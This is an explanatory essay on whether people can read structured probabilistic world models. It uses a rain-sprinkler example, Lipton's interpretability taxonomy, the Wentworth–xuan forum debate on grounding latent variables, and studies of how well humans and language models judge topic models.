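# Structured probabilistic world models and whether people can inspect them

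## What is a structured world model, and what does it mean to read one?

A world model is the part of an AI system or a brain that represents how its surroundings work and predicts what comes next. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can use it to try out alternatives before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* follows the idea from Craik into computing. Early AI researchers wrote world models by hand, such as the one that SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, used to answer questions about blocks on a simulated table. Hand-written models failed in messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. Neural networks revived the idea because they can build an approximation of their environment through training. Nobody writes that approximation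 by hand, so people can't simply look up what it contains.

A structured world model explicitly represents separate variables, the connections between them, and a rule for each connection. Causal graphs and probabilistic programs are the best-known kinds. Some researchers think people can read these models but not neural networks. However, the familiar examples are small, and people designed most of them. It is harder to say whether people can also read a model that a machine learns from raw experience.

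Most structured world models are generative models, which describe how hidden causes produce data. These hidden causes are called latent variables, and the system never observes them. A generative model can simulate data from causes, and it can also be used for inference, which means working out the probable values of the latent variables from observations. Structure learning means learning which variables exist and how they connect, as well as the numbers on the connections.

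van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, give the mathematics in one line. Write X for the latent variables and Y for the observations. The model is the joint distribution p(X, Y) = p(X) p(Y | X), where p(X), the prior, holds the beliefs before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the beliefs afterwards: p(X | Y) = p(X, Y) / p(Y). One of their examples is the Captcha, the distorted string of letters that websites use to keep out bots. It is fairly easy to write a program that picks a string and draws a distorted picture of it. Inference on that program turns a picture back into probable strings, and where noise hides a letter the posterior splits between the candidates, such as "aG8BPY" and "aG8RPY".

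### Rain, a sprinkler and wet grass

A Bayesian network is a graph with one node per variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The arrows never form a loop. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

Take three variables. It rained last night with probability 0.2. The sprinkler ran with probability 0.3, whatever the weather. The grass is wet if either happened. Rain and sprinkler each have an arrow to grass, and no arrow joins them to each other. The joint distribution is therefore P(rain) × P(sprinkler) × P(grass | rain, sprinkler), and only four combinations have any probability at all:

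| Rain | Sprinkler | Grass | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | wet | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| yes | off | wet | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| no | on | wet | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| no | off | dry | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |

Someone sees wet grass, which rules out the last row. The other three rows add up to 0.44. Rain accounts for 0.20 of that, so the probability of rain rises from 0.2 to 0.20 / 0.44, or about 0.45. Then they learn that the sprinkler was on. Only two rows remain, 0.06 and 0.24, so the probability of rain is 0.06 / 0.30, which is 0.2 again. Statisticians call this explaining away, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass, which is therefore no longer evidence of rain. If the sprinkler had been off, rain would have been certain.

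The graph has no arrow between the sprinkler and rain, which rules out the conclusion that sprinklers keep rain away. Someone who kept records only of mornings when the grass was wet might draw that conclusion, because they would find that it had rained every time the sprinkler was off and only one time in five when it was on. If the arrows stand for causes, the model can also be used to predict the effects of actions. Seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain to 0.45, but wetting the grass with a hose leaves it at 0.2. To calculate the second figure, one deletes the arrows into the grass node and sets the node to "wet".

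Graphs also save space. A full table for ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 entries. If no variable has more than three parents, a Bayesian network needs at most 80, split into small tables that each cover at most four variables.

The same model fits in a short probabilistic program:

```
rain      = sample(bernoulli(0.2))
sprinkler = sample(bernoulli(0.3))
wet       = rain or sprinkler
observe(wet == true)
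return rain
```

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program with two additions, a command that draws a random value and a command that conditions on an observation. The crudest way to do inference is to run the program many times and discard the runs that contradict the observation. Of 10,000 runs, about 4,400 end with wet grass, and about 2,000 of those have rain, so the estimated probability of rain given wet grass is 0.45. If we add a line that observes that the sprinkler is on, about 3,000 runs remain, 600 of them with rain, and the estimate falls to 0.2. Practical systems use less wasteful methods. van de Meent and colleagues show how to compile simple programs into a graph like the one above. A program with recursion can create a different number of variables on each run, in which case no single finite graph can represent it.

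A factor graph makes the arithmetic visible. Its nodes are variables and factors, and each factor is a function of the variables it is linked to. The lawn needs three factors: one holds the 0.2 for rain, one holds the 0.3 for the sprinkler, and one equals 1 if the grass is wet with rain or the sprinkler on, or dry with neither, and 0 otherwise. Inference passes messages along the links. When the grass is wet, the wetness factor sends the rain variable two numbers, 1 for "rain" and 0.3 for "no rain". These are the chances of wet grass in each case, since without rain only the sprinkler could have wet it. Multiplying them by the prior probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8, gives 0.20 and 0.24, and rescaling these to sum to one gives a 0.45 probability of rain, as before. If the sprinkler is also known to be on, the two numbers in the message are equal, so the probability of rain stays at its prior value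 of 0.2.

A neural network could learn to give the same answers from a long record of mornings. It might have twenty hidden units between its inputs and its output, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple function. Nobody chooses what each unit stands for. The sprinkler's 0.3 might not appear as a separate number, because its effect may be spread over many weights.

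Researchers can try to work out what the units represent after training, with mixed results. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) reviews some of these results. In models trained on protein sequences, interpretability tools recovered features that match known biological concepts such as binding sites. But a network trained on planetary orbits predicted the trajectories accurately without learning Newtonian mechanics, so an interpreter could not have found the law of gravitation in it.

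### What "reading" could mean

People who call a model readable may mean different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many machine learning papers declared their models interpretable without saying what the word meant. Lipton divided the meanings into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what someone can extract from it afterwards, such as a picture of what influenced an output or a sentence that justifies it. Such a sentence can be plausible and still misdescribe how the model got its answer.

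Lipton divided transparency further, by what a person understands. A whole model is simulatable if a person could take the inputs and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree means "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency means understanding how the training procedure behaves, for instance through a proof that it always arrives at one unique solution.

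A world model is supposed to be about something, so its variables need grounding, which is a reliable link between each variable and the thing in the world that people take it to stand for. Decomposability doesn't guarantee grounding, because each part of a model can have an intuitive explanation that is false. Suppose the "grass" node gets its value from a moisture sensor that sits under a dripping gutter. Every table in the model is as legible as before, but the node now tracks the gutter instead of the grass.

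Traceability is the ability to follow an output back through the steps and variables that produced it. In the lawn model, a reader can trace the 0.45 back to the message from the wetness factor, and from there to the 0.3 on the sprinkler. A reader who thinks 0.3 is too high can change it to 0.1, which raises the answer to 0.71. A reader can also trace a neural network's output in a sense, since every multiplication is on record, but the quantities along the way have no names.

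A world model is simulatable if a person can work out what it will do in a new case without running it. Most people can do this for a model with three variables. With thirty possible causes of wet grass, the full table of combinations has more than a billion rows, even if a gardener could explain each cause in a sentence. From here on, readability means grounding, traceability and simulatability together, as far as a person can achieve them.

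Lipton doubted that any class of model is inherently readable. A person can hold only so much in mind, so a linear model with thousands of inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Labelling a model's parts doesn't guarantee that readers will understand them either. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity, so a reader who looks only at that weight could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

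Lipton was writing mainly about supervised learning, where a model maps inputs to known answers, and touched only lightly on Bayesian methods. The doubt also applies to generative models, since it rests on the limits of human readers, and it may be even stronger there. Lipton observed that a decision tree can be very large while any single prediction follows one short path through it, so the size of a model and the work behind one answer are separate obstacles. With generative models the reverse is often true, and a short model needs a long inference. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, yet no computer can work out perfect play from them. The lawn example has the same problem outside the textbook. The chance of wet grass given rain is easy to state, but the chance of rain given wet grass depends on every other thing that could have wetted it, including snow, sleet and causes that nobody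 wrote down.

The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* ends with the rule that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should choose a specific definition of interpretability and show that the model meets it.

### Who makes the claim

The claim that explicit structure makes a world model readable comes from several fields, in stronger and weaker forms.

Posner and colleagues, in one of the most recent statements from causal modellers, propose "mechanistic world models", which consist of explicit variables, reusable mechanisms that act on them, and a structure that binds the two together for each new system. They argue that knowledge in this form would be interpretable by construction, with no need for analysis after training. They present a blueprint but no finished system that meets it.

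Researchers in probabilistic programming disagree about whether writing a model as a program makes it interpretable. Van de Meent and colleagues say that the models their languages can express range from engineering simulators, where every intermediate result has a meaning, to abstract models that nobody can interpret. On that view, a model is not interpretable just because it is a program. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), who include researchers in probabilistic programming, are more hopeful. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, and that the results may be "interpretable by default" if those language models learned from code that people wrote.

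The boldest version comes from active inference, a theory in which an agent has a generative model of its surroundings and acts to keep its predictions and sensations consistent. In *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) write that committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", because one has direct access to the agent's beliefs. They say the model's factors are "explicitly labeled", so a person can read each factor's contribution from the structure, provided they are fluent in how such models operate. They also suggest that a large language model could put the agent's beliefs into plain words. That would be a post hoc explanation in Lipton's sense, so it might not match how the agent actually works.

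Safety researchers want readable world models because some safety proofs depend on them. In the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, a verifier proves that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model, so the proof is only as reliable as the model. They rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it worked, placing trained black-box simulators near the bottom and causal models fully audited by human experts well above them. They concede that where the model must predict human behaviour, making it more readable may make it less accurate.

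In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and co-authors propose a system called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories of the world as sparse causal models in a form that people can understand. A second part, a neural network, would do the inference. They expect its quick answers to remain largely uninterpretable, like an expert's intuitions, but they want users to be able to demand increasingly detailed explanations of an answer. Under this proposal, people could read the theories but only some of the steps from theory to answer.

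### Supplied and learned variables

In the lawn model, a person chose to include a variable for rain and decided what it would mean. Rain is therefore a supplied variable, one whose meaning the designer or the dataset fixes before learning begins. A learned variable is one that the learning algorithm creates without giving it a name.

A machine can build much of a world model while using only the variables it is given. In the OpenWorld framework, from *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), the user declares the quantities that make up a state of the world, the possible actions and, in plain language, the rules. A language model then writes the simulator. The framework accepts the program only if it has the required form and runs in a sandbox without breaking any stated invariant on a set of test states. A second model may also criticise it. Much structure learning also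 relies on supplied variables. An algorithm given a spreadsheet with columns headed "rain", "sprinkler" and "grass" may work out the arrows and the numbers, but the headings came with the data.

*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the Neural Theorizer, which starts from raw observations without any text. It infers a program that would explain what it observes, built from primitive operations it has also learned, and it can recombine those operations to explain new phenomena. The result is explicit in the way a program is, with distinct pieces in a definite arrangement, but a person has to work out what each piece means. Posner and colleagues also want variables that emerge in training, with roles like those of position or mass. They say that classical methods for discovering causes or equations need the right variables at the outset,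 and that finding those variables in images and other raw measurements is still an open problem in general.

A learner given camera images of the lawn instead of the spreadsheet sees only pixels. It might create a variable, z7, that is high on most rainy mornings. This could represent rain, cloud, the darker picture that comes with both, or a blend of rain and sprinkler that has no English name. More pictures may not settle which, because without further assumptions, infinitely many sets of variables can fit the same observations equally well. A set of latent variables or a structure is identifiable if enough data would single it out, and much of the theory in this area concerns which assumptions guarantee this. Even then, someone still has to work out what the variables represent. The designer of the original lawn model didn't have to, so a sceptic can suspect that the model is easy to read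 more because of its labels than because of its graph.

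## Does explicit structure tell you what the variables mean?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued for this suspicion in a 2022 forum post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. Wentworth starts from a causal graph much like the lawn model. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, either can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. Most people find this graph easy to read, but the mathematics never uses the node names, so a program running the model would behave the same if they were random strings. The same graph could describe someone's sleep. The season would affect room temperature and exercise, both would affect sleep, and sleep would affect the next day's productivity.

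Wentworth accepts that causal models were never meant to connect their symbols to the world, but argues that making this connection is exactly what interpretability is about. Researchers who interpret a neural network hope to find, for example, a neuron that responds reliably to trees. The matching task for a graph is to find out what a node tracks without relying on its label. Wentworth thinks these are basically the same problem and that we're no better at solving it for graphs. A node's label can even mislead in a way that an unlabelled neuron can't, because a reader who sees "sprinkler" may believe they know what the node means.

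Six years earlier, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* had questioned the claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not, but its reason was largely that people can hold only so much in mind. Wentworth's argument is about grounding, so it applies even to a model with three variables. If we rename rain, sprinkler and grass as k3, q8 and w1, observing w1 still raises the probability of k3 from 0.2 to 0.45, but nothing in the arithmetic shows that k3 means rain.

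Several people who commented on the post replied that labels are informative because variables take their names from the data. In a conventional system, the value of "season" might come from a calendar and the value of "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. This is a good reply for supplied variables. If q8 gets its value from the valve sensor, anyone can trace the wire from q8 to the valve, whatever the node is called. The sensor might be in the wrong place, like the moisture sensor under the gutter, but a person can check. A latent variable has no data source of its own, so its meaning depends only on its relations to other variables, and these often aren't enough to determine it.

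### Different variables, same predictions

Suppose a moisture sensor in the lawn reads about 10 on 70% of mornings and about 40 on the rest. A mixture model explains this with a latent variable that picks one of two components each morning. Each component then produces readings that follow a bell curve. If N(x; m) is the height at x of a bell curve centred on m, the model's distribution over readings is

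p(x) = 0.7 × N(x; 10) + 0.3 × N(x; 40)

Component 1 is the dry one here. If we swap the two components' centres and weights, component 1 becomes the wet one and the sum stays the same. The likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the data, is therefore identical for both versions. Ten components have 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and two runs of the same learning algorithm may number them differently. A Bayesian with no initial preference between the two orderings here would average over both and get a centre of about 25 for component 1, although the sensor almost never reads 25.

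Swapping does limited harm because every version contains the same two components. A person can look at the mornings in each component and recognise which are wet. Rotation is more serious because it changes the variables themselves.

Psychologists use factor analysis to explain why people's scores on different tests rise and fall together. The model is x = Wz + e, where x holds the scores, z holds a few latent factors, e is noise and W holds the loadings, which are the weights of each factor in each score. The factors and the noise follow bell curves, and the factors are independent with variance one. The covariance matrix of the scores, which records how they vary together, is then WWᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ holds the variances of the noise. For any rotation matrix R, RRᵀ is the identity matrix, so replacing W with WR and z with Rᵀz gives the covariance WRRᵀWᵀ + Ψ, which equals WWᵀ + Ψ. A mean and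 a covariance matrix fully describe a distribution of this type, so no amount of data can distinguish the two versions.

In an example with three tests, rotating the verbal and numerical factors by 45 degrees turns them into a general factor and a second factor that measures a leaning towards numbers over words.

| Test | Verbal | Numerical | General | Numbers over words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | −0.42 |
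| Arithmetic | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Word problems | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |

With verbal and numerical factors, the covariance of vocabulary and arithmetic is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. With the rotated factors it is 0.50 − 0.18, also 0.32. The other covariances match too, and they would match for any angle of rotation, not just 45 degrees. One psychologist could therefore report that pupils have two separate abilities, and another could report one general ability plus a leaning. Their models would fit every pupil's scores equally well, but if the factors stand for causes, the psychologists would disagree about teaching. Raising verbal ability by one unit would add 0.8 to the vocabulary score and 0.2 to the arithmetic score, while raising general ability by one unit would add 0.71 to both.

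One commenter suggested that generative models have an advantage here, because a person can change a latent variable and see how the generated data changes. In an image model, for instance, they could see which part of the picture changes. This helps people describe what a variable does inside the model, but they still have to find out whether anything in the world corresponds to it. In the example above, this method would produce equally sensible descriptions of verbal ability and general ability.

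The factors can be rotated freely only because they follow bell curves. If they follow other distributions, enough data can usually determine the rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the factors open. One can also reorder a neural network's twenty hidden units without changing its output, but usually can't rotate them, because each unit applies a nonlinear function to its own input. So a factor model can leave its variables less determined than a neural network does, even though its structure is explicit.

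### When one set of variables translates into another

Wentworth has since studied when people can expect to recover a variable's meaning. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations using different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that its value could be worked out from the value of his.

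To answer this, Wentworth and Lorell divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and set two conditions on a latent variable. It satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known, so it accounts for everything they have in common. The unknown bias of a die, for example, mediates between its rolls. A latent variable satisfies redundancy if X₁ and X₂ are each enough on their own to determine it. In a photograph of a bike, the bike's colour is redundant if any small patch of the bike reveals it. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Well-separated chunks all have the same temperature, and once it is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about the state of another.

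They assume that both agents' latent variables satisfy mediation, and prove that Alice has her guarantee exactly when hers is also redundant. If the two parts of the observations, X₁ and X₂, each determine her variable, then they share the information about it. Bob's variable accounts for everything the two parts share, so it must determine hers. For the converse, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, because each trivially mediates between itself and the other. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so her variable must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is what redundancy means.

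If the conditions hold approximately, the guarantee also holds approximately. This matters because exact natural latents need a perfect constraint between the two parts, and Wentworth and Lorell say the interesting cases are usually approximate. In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they also reported a fatal flaw in a related proof, which they had hoped would show that their simpler way of setting up the problem lost no generality.

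The theorem offers some hope for grounding. If a human concept is a natural latent for some set of observations, then any AI that makes the same predictions, using latent variables that mediate between the same two parts of those observations, must hold the information needed to compute the concept. This holds whether the AI is a graph or a neural network, which fits Wentworth's original claim.

But a guaranteed translation between two sets of variables doesn't establish what either set means. Suppose the psychologists give hundreds of tests and divide them into two halves, each large enough to reveal both of a pupil's factors almost exactly. The verbal and numerical factors, taken as a pair, are then approximately a natural latent, and so is the pair made up of the general factor and the leaning. Each pair is a function of the other, as the theorem requires, because the rotation converts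 one into the other. The data still give the psychologists no reason to prefer one pair. The theorem also gives no method for finding the translation when nobody knows what either agent's variables stand for.

### Does a smaller model help?

In a comment under the 2022 post, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, called its point true and important but thought the title was too strong. He compared how many unlabelled parameters deep learning and probabilistic programming might need to solve the same problem. If deep learning needs 5,000 and probabilistic programming needs 5, he thinks the probabilistic program is obviously more interpretable. If they need a quadrillion and a trillion, the probabilistic program might still be more interpretable in some literal sense, but basically nobody can read either. Byrnes wanted the post to distinguish the probabilistic programs people write today,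 which have a handful of meaningful parameters, from those he expects at the scale of human-level AI, which would have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections inferred from data.

A small M makes grounding less work, though it doesn't supply any meanings. If a person needed one minute to identify each parameter, five parameters would take five minutes, 5,000 about two working weeks, and a trillion 1.9 million years.

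It's less clear that M would be much smaller than N. Another commenter expected flexible probabilistic programs, which can grow with the data, to need about as many parameters as deep learning. On this view, a model can be much smaller only if people already understand the process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in a physics experiment, or if the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything that can be learned from them. In neither case is the model small because a learner has found a compact description of a complicated world.

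Others in the thread suggested shrinking the model by having the system spend most of its computation on inference and planning. Its model of the world can then be much smaller than a neural network that performs equally well. This could help with grounding, but a small model may still need long inference, just as Go has short rules but takes a lot of computation to play well. A model with few parameters is therefore simulatable only if it is small enough for a person to do the inference too.

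### Building blocks with a meaning

The most developed case against Wentworth came from xuan, then a PhD student at MIT working on probabilistic programming. xuan granted that the variables in a learned Bayesian network or program often have uninformative names, but said this doesn't make its structure unreadable. In practice, the people who build a system to learn such models also design the space of models it searches, and they put meaning into that space.

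One of xuan's examples is the 2015 model of handwritten characters by Brenden Lake and colleagues, in which the learner searches for programs that generate characters. Another is a 2019 system by Feras Saad and colleagues that explains a series of measurements over time by combining simple patterns. An analyst can query the resulting programs for the probability that the series has a linear trend, a repeating cycle or a sudden change. The learner chooses how to combine pieces whose meanings people chose.

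This preserves traceability and the grounding of the pieces, though the grounding extends only as far as the designers' definitions. If a program reports a twelve-month cycle in airline traffic, "cycle" has an exact meaning because the designers wrote its formula. But the program's variables describe only the shape of the data, so a person has to supply the causes, such as school holidays or the weather.

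xuan also pointed to ways of adding names afterwards. Researchers were using natural language to guide program synthesis, which is the automatic search for a program that fits given examples or requirements, and were using language models to make deliberately obscured code readable again. xuan expected the same techniques to work on synthesised programs. Names that come from a language model are guesses, though, and would need checking against the world like any other label.

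Byrnes accepted that a program for handwritten characters could be readable, but argued that a model of everything might be a billion times more complicated. It would have to include the fact that tyres are usually black, rules of etiquette, and hunches about which inequality to try in a mathematics problem. Byrnes doubted that anyone could automatically put English labels on the intuitive models that the physicist Edward Witten uses to think about mathematics.

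xuan answered that large models people can read already exist, even if no individual understands the whole of any of them. The examples were the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which computes how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics around the world. These show that size alone doesn't make a model unreadable, but people built all of them, deciding what each part was for before they wrote it. xuan acknowledged this, saying that the difficult part is getting a machine to do the same and that program synthesis was still in its infancy.

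Wentworth replied to a similar point in the thread that large human-written programs are uninterpretable too. Their variables come to differ from what they are supposed to represent, and many ordinary bugs can be seen as cases of this. Calling such programs uninterpretable seems too strong when they have good documentation and tests, since engineers do manage to repair them. But Wentworth added that the problem is much worse in machine-generated systems of the same size. This concedes a good deal to the critics, since it means that how a model is built matters as well as its size.

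### Does explicit inference prevent hidden computation?

Another commenter accepted that large masses of Bayesian-network nodes aren't very legible but still considered neural networks far worse. A system built on a Bayesian network produces its answers with a known inference algorithm that combines many local constraints, whereas a neural network can do almost any kind of computation to reach its answer. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running a particular inference algorithm on a huge Bayesian network, they would count this as enormous progress, even if they couldn't read the Bayesian network. Anyone who builds with Bayesian networks from the outset starts with that knowledge.

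A reader can then trace an answer through steps of a known type, as with the messages in the factor graph of the lawn. It is harder to say whether this leaves less room for dangerous hidden computation. One commenter in the thread accepted part of the argument but compared the neural network with the Bayesian network alone, without the inference algorithm. In that comparison, both are circuits in which each part responds only to its neighbours.

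The grass node in the lawn model is an OR gate. Other tables of zeros and ones produce AND and NOT gates, and engineers can build any digital circuit from these. A large learned Bayesian network could therefore contain a planner, or a copy of a neural network, and a standard inference algorithm would run it. To rule this out, designers would have to restrict what the learner can put into the model, not just choose a well-understood inference algorithm.

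### Following a decision back

Darmani, a program-synthesis researcher, called the post idle speculation and asked which systems Wentworth had in mind. One example Darmani gave was work by Osbert Bastani, who approximated complicated learned models with decision trees. The tree in the figure Darmani posted turned out to approximate a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, but Bastani had done something similar for neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Darmani's other example was Deep3, a program-synthesis method that had matched the best language models of its day at predicting text one character at a time.

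Someone asked whether a decision tree that approximated GPT-3, then a leading language model, would be interpretable. A person could trace any single decision through the tree, but could hardly predict what the tree would do in new circumstances without running it. Darmani didn't know whether these methods had reached that scale, but said that being able to trace a decision was already an advantage over neural networks, and that one could make the same criticism of any large program.

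Both had a point, because a tree can be traceable without being simulatable. Suppose each decision takes only 20 tests. If the tree writes a thousand-word answer one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the next input, the answer takes 20,000 tests. A reader could check any one of them, but nobody would work through them all to predict the answer.

Ash Gray, replying to Darmani, suggested that the two sides were discussing different things. Darmani was talking about how a model's parts combine to produce an output, which is much easier to interpret in decision trees than in neural networks. Wentworth was talking about grounding, which a model can lack even when its path to a decision is clear.

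Much of the dispute was about the meaning of "interpretable". In another exchange, one commenter described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. The commenter called it interpretable because, although it works badly, anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. By Wentworth's standard it isn't interpretable, because it is labeled "tree" but detects green. A reader who predicts the failure does so by ignoring the label and tracing the node back to the pixels. This suggests that traceability can sometimes repair grounding, as long as the path from the variable to the raw data is short enough for a person to follow.

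### Where the two sides agree

By the end of the thread, the participants disagreed less than the post's title suggests. Nobody disputed that people can read small models with supplied variables. Wentworth accepted that learning makes the problem worse, and xuan accepted that machines couldn't yet write large models the way engineers do. Byrnes agreed that probabilistic models would be easier to read than neural networks, but wanted to discuss the possibility that people couldn't read either by the time AI reached human level. They disagreed mainly about how much readable structure a learner could keep as its model grew, and how much performance it would lose by doing so.

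xuan expected structured models to lose something in learning low-level visual patterns, but perhaps nothing in learning how objects such as furniture are put together. A later commenter on *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* was more pessimistic, arguing that pushing a deep-learning system gently towards sparse connections or symbolic programs leaves it about as messy as before, while pushing it hard cripples it. The commenter said that useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less compute-efficient, and that searching over symbolic programs is even less efficient. They still thought developers might find a middle setting that makes a system usefully easier to interpret while keeping most of its abilities.

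## How well do people read the probabilistic models they are given?

The people in that debate argued mostly from intuition about what readers can follow. Other researchers have given people models and measured how well they read them. Topic models are a well-studied case because they learn latent variables from text, and each variable comes with a list of words that looks much like a name.

### How a topic model describes a document

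A topic model is a generative model that explains a collection of documents by a limited number of themes, or topics. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the most influential version, a topic is a set of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. Every document mixes the topics in its own proportions. LDA generates a document in three steps:

1. Draw the document's topic proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one.
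2. For each word position, draw a topic according to those proportions.
3. Draw a word from that topic.

Suppose an article about downloading films is 50% technology, 30% film and 20% shopping. If "movie" has probability 0.02 in the film topic and 0.001 in the other two, its probability at any position in the article is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.001, or 0.0067. People don't write articles by drawing words at random from topics, but inference can still start from the actual documents and look for topics and proportions that make them probable.

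A researcher chooses the number of topics but not what they are about, so people add names such as "technology" and "film". The algorithm outputs each topic as thousands of word probabilities, and people usually read it by looking at the few most probable words.

### Finding the intruder

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, designed two tests of whether topics make sense to people. In word intrusion, a person tries to find the intruder among six words shown in random order. Five are the topic's most probable words, and the intruder is improbable in that topic but probable in another. Most people can pick out "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. If the five topic words have nothing obvious in common, people have to guess, and they find the intruder about one time in six.

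In topic intrusion, a person sees a document's title and opening sentences, along with the top eight words of each of four topics. Three of the topics are the document's main topics according to the model. The person has to find the one that doesn't belong.

Chang and colleagues fitted LDA and two related models to 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. One, probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), fits each document's topic proportions separately instead of drawing them from a shared distribution. The other, the correlated topic model (CTM), allows topics to be correlated, so a document about film can be more likely to discuss theatre too. Eight paid online workers did each task.

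The CTM usually predicted unseen documents best. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, it gave the words in a new article an average rank of 852 out of a vocabulary of 15,273, compared with 930 for LDA and 945 for pLSI. But its topics did worst with human readers. Across the three models, better prediction tended to go with lower word intrusion scores, and Chang and colleagues suggest that finer-grained topics are less useful to people.

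Word intrusion may exaggerate the CTM's problem, because when two topics are closely correlated, an intruder word from one can fit quite well in the other. This explains the topic-intrusion results less well. In that test the intruder is a topic with a low probability in the document, and a topic closely correlated with the document's main topics usually wouldn't have a low probability.

LDA did fairly well, and workers found the word intruder about 80% of the time. It still produced some odd topics, including one whose top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder. On topic intrusion, people's choices matched LDA's topic assignments for the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but not for the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

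### Scoring topics without people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so developers adopted automatic scores of coherence. The standard one is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which is high when a topic's top words tend to appear near each other in a reference collection. For words a and b, it is

NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

Suppose each of two words appears in one in a thousand ten-word stretches of text. If they appear together only as often as expected by chance, in one in a million stretches, the score is 0. If they appear together in one in ten thousand, the score is 0.5, and if they always appear together, it is 1.

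Early studies found that NPMI agreed reasonably well with people's judgements of classical topic models such as LDA, and developers kept using it for neural ones. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed forty neural models whose developers all claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, and found that none of the papers had systematically tested that claim with people. The study then compared LDA with two neural models, using at least fifteen people per topic. D-VAE, one of the neural models, had by far the highest NPMI. In the human tests, D-VAE did better than LDA on word intrusion, but people rated LDA's topics higher.

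Hoyle and colleagues also drew random sets of topics in pairs and compared each pair as if the two sets came from different models. When NPMI, an automatic score, showed a significant difference, people's judgements showed no meaningful difference in 31% to 48% of cases, depending on the task and the text. The lowest such rate for any automatic score was 19%.

One reason is that automatic scores favour obscure topics. D-VAE had a topic of abbreviations from company earnings reports, including "6mo", "otc" and "qtr". These abbreviations often appear together, so the topic's NPMI was high, but people rated it only 1.6 out of 3.

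Another topic, from LDA, included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "broker" and "weeks", and only 23% of people found the intruder. These words are typical of property listings in the New York Times. The topic may therefore be a well-grounded variable, since it corresponds to a real kind of document, but the crowdworkers saw only the words. Word intrusion tests whether a topic's words suggest a name. Someone has to look at the documents to check whether the name is right, and even in topic intrusion people see only the start of each one.

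Since at least 2023, researchers have also used language models in place of human readers. *S2WTM* (2025) had GPT-4 do both the rating and the word-intrusion tasks. *ProxAnn* (2025) points out that such imitations of the human tasks cover only a topic's top words, and that their agreement with people is mixed, with older coherence scores sometimes agreeing better. *Proposing Topic Models and Evaluation Frameworks for Analyzing Associations with External Outcomes* (2026), which analyses company reviews, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate qualities such as how well each label matched its topic, and checked its ratings against people's. *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026) still used human judges for topics that a language model had produced from survey answers. The judges assessed whether each topic was interpretable, whether it fitted the survey question and whether it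 was too specific.

Language models can also name the topics. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of virtual reality software, puts the cost of labelling 50 to 100 topics with GPT-4o at under $10, even for more than a million documents. A language model trained on many newspapers might recognise the property listings where the crowdworkers didn't. But people may be less likely to check a label against the documents if it is fluent.

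### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

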